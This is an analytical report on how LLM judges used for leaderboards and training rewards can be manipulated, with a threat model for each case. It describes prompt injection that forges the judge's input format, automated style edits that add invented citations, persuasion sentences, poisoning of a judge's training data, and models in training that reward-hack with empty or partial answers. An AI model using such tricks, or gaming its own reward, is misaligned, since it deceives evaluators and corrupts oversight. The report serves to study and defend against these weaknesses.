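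Correcting for length can also create a new way to manipulate the score. Dubois and colleagues cut all but the best of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. The regression attributed the poor results to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% without the correction to 25.9% with it. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the win rate to 12.2%. The GPT-4 versions in their ranking all scored at least 30% with complete answers, so truncation would not have helped a real competitor.

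### One answer to every question

Zheng and colleagues tested a more extreme case, a "null model" that ignores the question and always returns the same text. A human judge would never prefer that text to a real answer.

The researchers first tried 16 persuasive texts containing self-praise, such as claims to meet all the criteria. The examples they report won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. They then wrote a text by hand that imitates the format in which the judge receives its material. It contains an instruction to disregard the real answers, followed by another question with two blank answers. A judge that mistakes the forged format for the real one ends up comparing the two blanks. The GPT-4 judge tended to favour the first answer in such cases, so the labels in the text are arranged to make that choice count for the null model, whichever order the real answers appear in.

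The hand-written text contains an instruction, so it is prompt injection rather than a shallow edit. Devising it took close study of the judge's public prompt, but anyone can copy the finished text in minutes.

Zheng and colleagues then put a string of nonsense in front of the text and improved it by random search, changing parts of it and keeping whatever made the judge more favourable. For AlpacaEval, the search took 384 steps and used ten questions from a different public collection. This optimised attack requires programming and many queries. The table shows the two stages separately. Arena-Hard-Auto is another pairwise leaderboard, with 500 questions, and MT-Bench scores answers to 80 questions pointwise from 1 to 10.

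| Measure | Best verified model, late 2024 | Hand-written text alone | With searched prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval, corrected win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

By itself, the hand-written text beat the best verified model only on AlpacaEval, and much of its lead there came from the length correction. This correction estimates how the text would have done at the baseline's length. Because the text is short, the correction raised its win rate by 17 points.

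The hand-written text's success also depended heavily on the judge. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with two Llama 3 models, the text's corrected win rate was 2.9% with the smaller model and 0.4% with the larger. They suggest that the Llama models are less easily misled because they are worse at following instructions. Someone who copied the text without running a search would have gained almost nothing from these judges, but a longer search raised both win rates to about 95%.

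A perplexity filter, which flags unusual wording, did not reliably catch the hand-written text because some ordinary answers scored at least as high. Keeping the exact judging prompt secret did not help much. With the smaller Llama judge, prefixes found using paraphrased prompts still achieved a corrected win rate of 92% on the real prompt. The obvious defence is to read a few answers, since a person would notice at once that they were all the same.

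### Learning which style a judge likes

A developer who wants to avoid notice would keep the real answers and change their style. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, automated this with a program called BITE. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who edited research papers.) BITE has eight types of edit, all based on known preferences of LLM judges:

- add length without new facts
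- add Markdown formatting, such as bold or headings
- add an emoji
- turn the answer into structured data
- make the tone cheerful
- add an interesting but irrelevant detail
- add an invented citation
- claim that most people or earlier evaluators approve of the answer

The program treats the choice of edit as a bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. For each question, BITE repeats these steps:

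1. It picks at random one of the three best answers it has so far.
2. It chooses an edit.
3. A small, cheap language model makes the edit.
4. The judge scores the new answer. The reward is the change from the score of the answer before the edit.
5. BITE updates its estimate for that edit and keeps the three highest-scoring answers.

It chooses the edit b with the highest value of

xᵀθ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

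where x is a list of numbers that represents the question and the current answer. The first term is the predicted gain, based on the weights θ_b that BITE has learned for that edit. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A_b records where BITE has already tried the edit, so the bonus is large for edits it has seldom tried on similar answers, and α sets how much the bonus counts. The budget is 25 rounds per question, and BITE needs only the judge's scores, which makes this a black-box attack.

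Yang and colleagues tested BITE on five judge models: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B. They report an attack success rate above 65% and gains of 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. In the main text, they count any rise in score as a success, but in the detailed results they require a rise of at least one point, or a better verdict in a pairwise comparison. Under the stricter definition, BITE succeeded at least 94% of the time in pointwise scoring and between 65% and 79% of the time in pairwise comparison.

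### How much of BITE's gain comes from learning?

The detailed results include three simpler methods. These figures are for factual questions from AlpacaEval, where style should matter least.

| Method | Pointwise success | Average pointwise gain | Pairwise success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One general rewrite for fluency and clarity | 64.1% | 1.38 | 32.7% |
| Repeated general rewrites | 78.3% | 1.86 | 49.5% |
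| Style edits chosen at random | 94.8% | 2.73 | 64.7% |
| BITE | 96.0% | 2.85 | 69.5% |

Choosing the edits at random worked almost as well as learning which to choose, as BITE does. BITE's advantage was also small when the judges compared the final answers directly. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a list of eight tricks and a short script, without a bandit algorithm.

Part of the gain may be luck, because BITE keeps the highest score from 25 attempts. If scores are as noisy as Yagubyan measured, the best of 25 scorings of an unchanged answer would be about 1.2 points above its average. The repeated rewrites also had 25 attempts, so they are a fairer comparison than the original answers. BITE scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than them in pointwise scoring, which is a better estimate of the style edits' effect.

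Yang and colleagues describe the edits as preserving meaning. They checked this with GPT-5, which gave near-perfect similarity scores to edits that added length or formatting but only 0.72 out of 1 to edits that added invented citations. A false citation makes an answer worse, and so does a false claim that other evaluators approved of it. These edits are still shallow, but a reader who checked the citation would have reason to lower the score.

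All five judges tended to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers with italics. Special characters raised scores from Gemini and Qwen but lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek. Answers optimised for one judge often failed with another. This would matter to an author facing an unknown AI reviewer, but leaderboard operators usually tell developers which judge they use.

### Why style corrections missed it

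Yang and colleagues tested a correction modelled on the one for Chatbot Arena. It predicts the score from surface features such as length and headings, then subtracts the part attributed to style. The correction had almost no effect. On AlpacaEval, BITE's answers averaged 8.55 before it and 8.57 after. A more flexible version with 18 features, including emoji and citations, did no better.

They conclude that BITE exploits preferences too subtle for such features to capture. That is possible, but their own analysis of the judges' preferences found that simple features such as length and italics affected scores. Their correction may instead have been too weak. It predicted scores from style alone, so large differences in question difficulty may have hidden the effect of style. AlpacaEval's correction accounts for both the model and the question, and might have removed more of the gain.

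Rewriting the answers worked much better. A language model removed the stylistic features from every answer before the judge saw it. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average score for BITE's answers from 8.55 to 6.67, close to the 6.29 for rewritten answers that BITE had not edited. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the two averages were almost equal, but rewriting lowered the scores of answers BITE had not edited by 0.64 points. Rewriting also adds a model call for every answer and can remove formatting that readers find useful.

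Randomly varying the judge's prompt cut the gain from 3.11 to 1.77 points. A prompt-injection detector caught none of BITE's answers, as expected, since they contain no instructions.

### Persuading the judge of a wrong answer

Self-praise failed for the null model, whose output contained no answer, but it can work slightly better when attached to a plausible answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to mathematics problems from six collections. They then added sentences based on seven persuasion techniques and asked 14 LLM judges to score the solutions from 0 to 5. The added sentences did not correct the errors, so any systematic rise in score is undeserved.

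Their main results cover four of the judges, giving 24 combinations of judge and collection for each technique. The average rise they report counts only the combinations where the score went up. The last column, calculated from their published scores, also includes the combinations where it went down.

| Technique | What the added sentence does | Average rise where scores rose | Average change overall |
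| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Says the judge has approved similar work before | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Authority | Says an expert has checked the solution | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Reciprocity | Asks the judge to reward the writer's effort | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Identity | Says a logical model would naturally agree | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Majority | Says most people agree | 1.4% | −0.7% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 1.2% | 0.4% |
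| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 0.9% | −1.0% |

The most effective technique added only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Appeals to pity and claims that most people agree lowered scores more than they raised them. GPT-4o gave lower scores in 28 of its 42 combinations, so Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that all the judges are vulnerable is true only in the sense that each raised some scores.

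Combining techniques had a larger effect. With Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model, as the judge, the best pair of techniques raised scores by 6% to 11%. The same judge also compared two sets of solutions to 100 problems. Adding a consistency claim to the first set raised its wins from 36% to 42% of comparisons, while its losses fell only from 41% to 40.5%. Most of the extra wins had been ties, so persuasion may matter most when two answers are close.

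Hwang and colleagues told the judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. This weakened some techniques, including consistency and pity, but not identity or reciprocity. Asking for an explanation before the score tended to make the problem worse, because the judge sometimes repeated the persuasive claim as a reason for a higher score. Both tests used one small model and one set of problems, and newer judges may respond differently.

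### Spacing and indentation

Adding blank lines would be the easiest edit for an attacker to make, if it alone could raise a score. Promptfoo's *LLM Judge Fragility*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, warns that attackers can inflate benchmark scores with trivial reformatting. The study behind the entry, *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), draws more cautious conclusions. It presents a testing tool from RAND, an American research organisation, and reports results for four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

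They changed the blank lines between paragraphs, the spaces within lines or the indentation, and left the words alone. On ten student essays with scores from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score in 35%, 52.5% and 40% of cases. The figure for exact copies of the essays was 37.5%, so the judges were about as unreliable when nothing had changed.

The tests also compare each score with a fixed label, not with the judge's own earlier score, so a judge that always differed from the label by one point would fail every test despite being perfectly consistent. Results on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests where the judge answers yes or no, support the warning a little more. Agreement was between 50% and 62% after layout changes, compared with 68% for exact copies, but the samples were tiny and the judges differed a lot from one another.

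Dev and colleagues do not report whether layout changes raised or lowered scores, which a developer would need to know before using the trick. Their results give operators a good reason to standardise spacing before judging, which takes almost no effort, but they are not evidence that changing the spacing improves a model's leaderboard rank.

### What operators have changed

The best-documented changes are statistical corrections. AlpacaEval introduced its length correction in 2024. Human voters have similar preferences, so in August of that year Chatbot Arena described a method for separating style from substance in their votes.

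Both corrections adjust for traits that can occur without cheating, such as writing too much. Neither can detect a constant answer, and AlpacaEval's correction increased the null model's win rate. Zheng and colleagues therefore want separate measures against cheating, such as detectors for manipulated answers. A check for identical answers would be an easy first measure, but a developer could get past it by adding the hand-written text to real answers. Zheng and colleagues found that this also works once a search has tuned the text.

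### The threat model for chatbot leaderboards

The effort entries for style and copied text are estimates. The penalties are also estimates, because none of the studies describes leaderboard operators punishing anyone.

| Entry | Longer or more formatted answers | Copied hand-written text | Search for style edits or a prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A higher win rate | A top place without a good model | A top place, or a lead over a close rival |
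| Knowledge | That judges like length and formatting | The judge's prompt, which is often public | The judge model; its prompt helps |
| Access | The developer's own model | The submitted answers | The submitted answers and a copy of the judge |
| Skill | Writing one sentence in a prompt | Copying and pasting | Ability to write or run a program |
| Effort | Minutes | Minutes, if someone has published a text that works on the judge | 25 judge calls per question for BITE, or about 20,000 for all of AlpacaEval |
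| Feedback | A win rate, as often as the developer pays for one | The same | A score after every edit |
| Penalty | Probably none; a correction may remove the gain | Removal and damage to the developer's reputation if anyone reads the answers | Little for style edits; as for copied text if there is a nonsense prefix |

There are far fewer chatbot developers than job applicants or students, but each has more to gain and can afford thousands of trial runs. The easiest edit is to ask the model for detailed answers. Intent is hard to prove in this case because the developer may be trying to please users, the judge or both, and the answers look the same either way.

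## Training rewards: empty answers that a judge accepts

Developers use LLM judges to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning, the model in training answers a large number of questions, a scorer gives each answer a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that rewarded answers become more likely. If every question has a reference answer, a simple program can do the scoring by comparing the two, but it often fails when the model writes the right answer in another form, such as a fraction instead of a decimal. An LLM judge copes better with this. It reads the question q, the reference answer a* and the model's output o, and decides whether the output matches the reference:

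J(q, a*, o) → yes or no

A yes from the judge earns a reward of 1, and a no earns 0. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a public test of such judges, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time and a rule-based program 67%.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model wrote four answers to each question. During training, its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its outputs were the same two-word heading, which would normally introduce some reasoning, with nothing after it. Almost all the rest were similar openings, such as a promise to work step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

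The researchers then gave ten content-free answers to a range of judges, so every acceptance is a false positive. Four of the answers contained no words: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openings: the heading, the promise, and the word "solution" in four languages. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each judge accepted these answers, averaged over all ten. The last column gives the highest rate for any single answer on any one question set.

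| Judge | Mixed subjects | General reasoning | Grade-school maths | High-school maths | Olympiad maths | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
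| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |

The worst case matters more than the average, because a model in training can exploit a single empty answer that works. General-Verifier, a judge built for this job, accepted fewer than 10% of empty answers on average, but it accepted the two-word heading on 87% of Olympiad problems. Results on one kind of question are also a poor guide to results on another. Claude 4 Sonnet hardly ever accepted empty answers to mixed-subject questions, but it accepted more than a quarter of those to Olympiad problems.

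### Why large judges did worse

Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers about five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of the submitted one. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. The larger model's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on high-school maths, which fits the explanation. On general reasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also cause false positives there. Removing the question is also less practical here, because a judge may need it to tell whether two long answers agree.

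Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the larger Qwen model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller one.

### Retraining the judge on empty answers

Su and colleagues had already trained a judge from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty answers to this data. To make them, they had GPT-4o mini write full solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just restates the task, and labelled it wrong. None of the ten test answers appeared among the added answers.

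The resulting judge, Master-RM, accepted the test answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The fairest comparison is Su and colleagues' judge, which had already reduced the average from the original model's 12.6% to 1.1%. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from ordinary training as a judge, perhaps helped by a different prompt. The extra examples made more difference to the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%, and they did not make the judge noticeably less accurate on real answers.

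These tests used ten fixed strings, but a model in training can try others. A program that searched for phrases similar to the known ones quickly found new ones that worked on GPT-4o, which accepted one of them on half of the grade-school problems. A blocklist of known phrases would miss the new ones.

### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges are not reliably safer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 maths problems. Some were empty, while others claimed to be correct or contained an instruction to the judge. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the two-word heading on only 3.2% of problems, but accepted a single opening bracket on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems, and xVerify, a specialised judge with only half a billion parameters, on at most 0.4%.

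A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of whether it will accept empty ones. One small judge scored 97.9% on real answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from, but it accepted the heading as an answer on 61% of problems, compared with 37% for the original model.

These are all open models. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests 14 judges that read both images and text, including commercial models. A plausible explanation made all of them except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to accept an answer. This weakness differs from accepting a blank answer, but training could exploit it just as easily, since models usually explain their answers anyway.

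### Rubrics and partial answers

Open-ended questions have no single reference answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric and set the reward to the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met. A blank answer should earn little from a competent judge, but an answer that half-meets many criteria can earn too much.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions. At regular intervals, they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 whether the answers met the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The table shows the share of new credits that all three rejected.

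| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges often gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part, or for a claim the answer never explicitly made. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the reward kept rising, but performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

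A stronger judge reduced these errors but could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random set of criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. Leaving out 30% to 50% of them worked best.

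### An attacker with no intentions

In the other four cases, a person usually chooses the edit. Here the developer wants the model to solve problems, and the manipulation comes from the training algorithm, which makes rewarded answers more likely even if they were rewarded only for length or formatting. The empty answers contain no instruction, so they are closer to shallow edits than to prompt injection, though they replace the work rather than change its appearance.

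Skill is therefore a poor guide to how likely this is. The algorithm needs only varied answers and a score for each. It doesn't require knowledge of the judge's weaknesses or, unlike poisoning the judge's training data, access to the judge's training. A job applicant might get a few dozen replies in a year, whereas the model in the collapsed run got 120,000 scores. The run included a small penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it was not enough to prevent the collapse.

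### One answer in 10,000

Suppose a model writes a particular empty answer once in every 10,000 attempts, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. A person who wrote it at the same rate would have a 0.1% chance of producing it in ten answers. Over 120,000 answers, the model would write it about 12 times and be rewarded about 11 times. The chance that the model would never write it is 0.9999^120,000, or about six in a million.

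Each reward then makes the next empty answer more likely. The size of this effect depends on the other answers to the same question. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

An empty answer that the judge accepts gets more reinforcement on questions the model cannot solve. If it is the only one of eight answers accepted, as can happen on a hard question, its advantage is about 2.5. If it is one of six accepted, the empty answer's advantage is about 0.5.

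Suppose that the share of empty answers doubles every 25 steps, and that the model writes 512 answers per step:

| Step | Share of empty answers | Empty answers per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.16% | 0.8 |
| 200 | 2.6% | 13 |
| 300 | 41% | 210 |

For the first 100 steps or more, nobody watching the average reward would notice anything.

The doubling time is invented, and real growth probably starts more slowly, because one empty answer every 20 steps gives the algorithm little to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar case. Their starting model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, wrote 19 worthless answers in 174,760, or about 1.1 in 10,000. They counted a pattern of worthless answers as spreading once wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points. No pattern spread in control runs of 76,800 answers each.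 When they fine-tuned the model to write such answers more often before reinforcement learning, a pattern spread in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones.

Each pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards by then. At the example's rate of nine rewards per 100,000 answers, reaching those counts would take between 2.6 million and 8.9 million answers, or fewer if the rate rose. A flaw this rare is almost certain to appear in an ordinary run, but it may not spread unless the run is very long. The model in the collapsed run probably wrote bare openings more often than this from the start.

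### Which flaw spreads first

Lyu and colleagues predicted which pattern would spread first by multiplying how often the model writes each one by how often the judge accepts it. In one run, the judge accepted a bare claim of proof 90% of the time and a claim of expertise 61% of the time. But the model claimed expertise in 2.1% of its answers and made a bare claim of proof in only 0.6%, so claims of expertise earned more rewards and spread first. Multiplying the two rates picked the right pattern in all 12 runs, while the judge's acceptance rate alone picked it in 6. Testing only the judge can therefore identify the wrong flaw as the most urgent.

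Fixing one flaw may also just expose another. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had spread first in two of the runs, a different one spread only 10 or 20 training steps later than the first had. These results all come from one small model and maths problems with whole-number answers.

A model may also take a long time to exploit a judge's flaw, or never do so. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge artificial preferences, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. During training, the model began exploiting the preference in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. They suggest that it didn't in the other two because it wrote the rewarded feature too rarely.

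Researchers disagree about how much training amplifies a judge's errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts the view that a model only inherits these errors with the view that training makes them more frequent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) supports the first view for small models trained for 400 steps to write code, with imperfect tests as the reward. It attributes the wrong programs that passed to training selecting among programs the models could already write. But the collapsed run is hard to explain without amplification, since a useful model would not start out giving the same empty answer 94% of the time.

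### The threat model for training rewards

The "attacker" in this table is the training process. The first column covers judges with a reference answer, and the second covers judges with a rubric.

| Entry | Empty answer | Partial answer that earns full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | None; the algorithm raises the reward | The same |
| Knowledge | None about the judge beyond its rewards | The same |
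| Access | Every answer the model writes | The same |
| Skill | None | None |
| Effort | No extra work; 120,000 answers in the collapsed run | No extra work; the errors accumulate over the run |
| Feedback | A yes or no for every answer | A reward for every answer, based on a verdict for each criterion |
| Penalty | Usually little or none during training; the developer may discard the run | The same, if anyone notices |

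The developer runs the judge, is also the victim of the manipulation, and can inspect everything the model writes. The developer can easily catch empty answers by reading a few outputs or plotting their average length. Partial answers look normal and the reward keeps rising, so the developer needs a second, stronger judge that isn't used in training to catch them.

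## Skill, access and effort compared across the cases

Padding an essay takes seconds, while tampering with a judge's training data usually takes an insider. The threat models so far describe such differences in words, so it is hard to say how large they are. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, uses a points system. Its evaluators give each attack points for the resources it requires. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), also the standard ISO/IEC 18045, calls the result the "attack potential".

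### A points scale for attacks

An evaluator gives the attack points for five factors and adds them up.

| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
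| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

Companies share restricted knowledge with partners under non-disclosure agreements. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few people have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack requires. The window is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and difficult if it needs a month or 100 copies.

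A total of 0 to 9 is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything above 24 Beyond High. If an attack rated Basic succeeds against a product, the product fails even the lowest level of vulnerability assessment.

The standard's own example is an attack on a computer terminal that accepts 60 guesses an hour at a pass number. The shortest pass numbers have four different digits and 5,026 possibilities, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. A layman with standard equipment could do this within a week, and the attack scores 1. Common Criteria describes it as below Basic, although its table starts Basic at 0. The points have no mathematical proof, and the standard allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies.

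### The five cases on the scale

No certification body has rated manipulations of AI scorers. The scores below apply the scale informally to one manipulation from each case and, for comparison, to an attack on a judge's training data. Another assessor could reasonably score several entries one level higher or lower.

| Manipulation | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
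| Hidden skill list in a résumé | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Padding or keywords in homework | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search for a higher-scoring abstract | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Longer answers on a chatbot leaderboard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty answers during training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoning 1% of a judge's training data | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 |

**Time.** Changing a résumé, a homework answer or a prompt for longer answers takes minutes. The abstract search also takes minutes per paper, but writing and testing the search program could take a few days. Empty answers from a model in training take no extra time, because the training run happens anyway. Poisoning might take a month, but that is a guess at the time needed to get access to the data and alter it.

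**Expertise.** The abstract search requires some programming, so the attacker counts as proficient. Poisoning requires understanding how a judge learns from examples. The other manipulations need no specialist skill, though a leaderboard entrant must already have a chatbot.

Most of these cases require no inside knowledge of the scorer. Job postings supply the keywords for a résumé, and Edgenuity published its keyword rule. Li and colleagues could raise ratings without knowing the reviewer's model or prompt. The preference for long answers is widely known, and a model in training needs no information about the judge. By contrast, a developer would probably keep a judge's training data within one team.

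The **window** for applicants and authors is rated easy rather than unlimited, because they normally get one submission for each job or conference. Pupils on a homework platform, leaderboard developers and models in training can keep trying. Poisoning gets a moderate rating on the assumption that the attacker needs several days inside the data pipeline.

**Equipment.** Zhang and colleagues assume the applicant has a PDF editor but cannot see or query the employer's system. The other submitters need an ordinary computer and, at most, a paid chatbot or model account. A training run uses expensive hardware, but Common Criteria counts equipment as standard if it is already part of the target. Poisoning requires only a way to edit text files.

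All five cases are in the Basic band, and each would stay there if any one of its entries rose by a level. A scorer certified on these terms would therefore have to withstand all five. The score for poisoning is less stable, because changing one entry by one level could put it anywhere from 17 to 27, which spans Moderate to Beyond High.

### What access to the training data buys

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the poisoning attack in *BADJUDGE*. They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, to score answers from 1 to 5, using 100,000 examples. In 1% of these, about 1,000, they inserted a meaningless two-letter word and changed the score to 5, so the judge learned to associate the word with top marks. They also trained a chatbot to put the word in every answer. On 80 test questions, the chatbot's average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and it got the top score 81% of the time.

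The attack depends heavily on what the attacker can change. Tong and colleagues compared three levels of access, with 10% of the examples poisoned.

| Attacker's position | Control over the examples | Average before | Average after | Top scores after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author of web pages that a developer may collect | Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Dishonest annotator | Text and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
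| Someone with full control of training | Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

The chatbot in the last row scored 4.9 with the poisoned judge but averaged 1.6 with an unpoisoned GPT-4o mini, so the higher score had little to do with merit. The figure for web pages is probably the most relevant to an outsider, and even that assumes the attacker supplies a tenth of the judge's examples. Two subtler triggers, a writing style and a sentence structure, did not raise the score at all at this level. The 1% result requires full control, which Tong and colleagues call impractical.

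Poisoning produces a much larger rise than any shallow edit to an honest answer. But a developer who only wants to move up a few places could just ask the chatbot for longer answers.

### Finding a trick and copying one

Common Criteria's elapsed time covers discovering a weakness, working out an attack and carrying it out. Someone who copies a trick skips most of this. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, compares rating methods and describes a version for smart cards that scores identification and exploitation separately. More than four months of work adds 6 points if spent finding the attack and 10 if spent using it, so an attack that is slow to repeat counts as harder than one that was slow to discover.

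Scoring finding an attack separately from copying it makes a large difference for some shallow edits and injections. If Zheng and colleagues' hand-written answer for AlpacaEval took an expert a week to devise, finding it would score 7 on the ordinary scale, while copying it scores 0. Résumé templates and short videos can make hidden text similarly easy to copy, because they supply both the idea and the steps.

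A reworded abstract can't be reused because it suits only one paper. Other authors can copy the program that reworded it, but they still have to run it on their own work. Copying also does little to make access easier. If someone published complete instructions for poisoning a judge, the attack might lose its 6 points for expertise, but the remaining 15 would still put it in the Moderate band. Shallow edits are easy to copy because the submitter already has the file.

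### What the scale leaves out

The scale fits AI scorers badly in several ways, because its designers had products such as locked terminals and chips in mind.

The rating system gives no points for a lack of feedback. Two homework platforms could get the same rating even if one returns scores immediately and the other after a month, though trial and error is much easier with immediate scores.

It also makes little distinction between one attempt and thousands. The window of opportunity counts copies of the product because an attack on a chip may destroy it, but a judge can score any number of answers without damage. The manipulation in the collapsed training run still scores 0, even though the model produced 120,000 answers.

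The Common Criteria rating also leaves out penalties. Its "window of opportunity" factor covers the chance that someone notices the attacker during access, but not what happens to the attacker afterwards. Common Criteria discusses motivation at length but gives it no points, partly because it is hard to turn a motive into a probability of attack.

Finally, the scale treats an attack as either working or not. The abstract search works on only some papers, and an author would want to know how often before paying for it. Missing knowledge often reduces the success rate without preventing the attack. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran 13,000 tests on image classifiers and found that attacks developed on one model were weaker against targets with a different design or training set. Simple edits to the images were effective. Their experiments did not include text,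 but they suggest that an attack with more points on the scale is not always better.

### When an edit pays

A rational submitter would make an edit if its expected benefit is larger than its expected cost:

(p₁ − p₀) × W > E + d × F

Here p₀ is the chance of success without the edit and p₁ is the chance with it. W is the value of the prize, E is the cost of the effort, d is the chance of detection, and F is the cost of the penalty.

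A hypothetical applicant values an interview at $1,000. A hidden skill list would raise the chance of getting one from 10% to 16%, so the expected benefit is $60. The effort costs $5. If the employer finds the list, it will refuse all the applicant's future applications, a loss the applicant values at $500.

| Chance of detection | Expected benefit | Effort | Expected penalty | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
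| 5% | $60 | $5 | $25 | +$30 |
| 15% | $60 | $5 | $75 | −$20 |

The applicant should hide the list at a detection rate of 5% but not at 15%, and the decision changes at 11%. An employer can therefore deter the trick without catching most manipulators, provided the penalty is large and applicants know about it. The example keeps the benefit fixed for simplicity, but a detected applicant would normally lose the interview as well, so better detection would also reduce p₁.

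An applicant's decision depends on the chance of detection, d, that they perceive. If fear of discovery caused the recent fall in hidden text, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, applicants' estimate of d must have risen.

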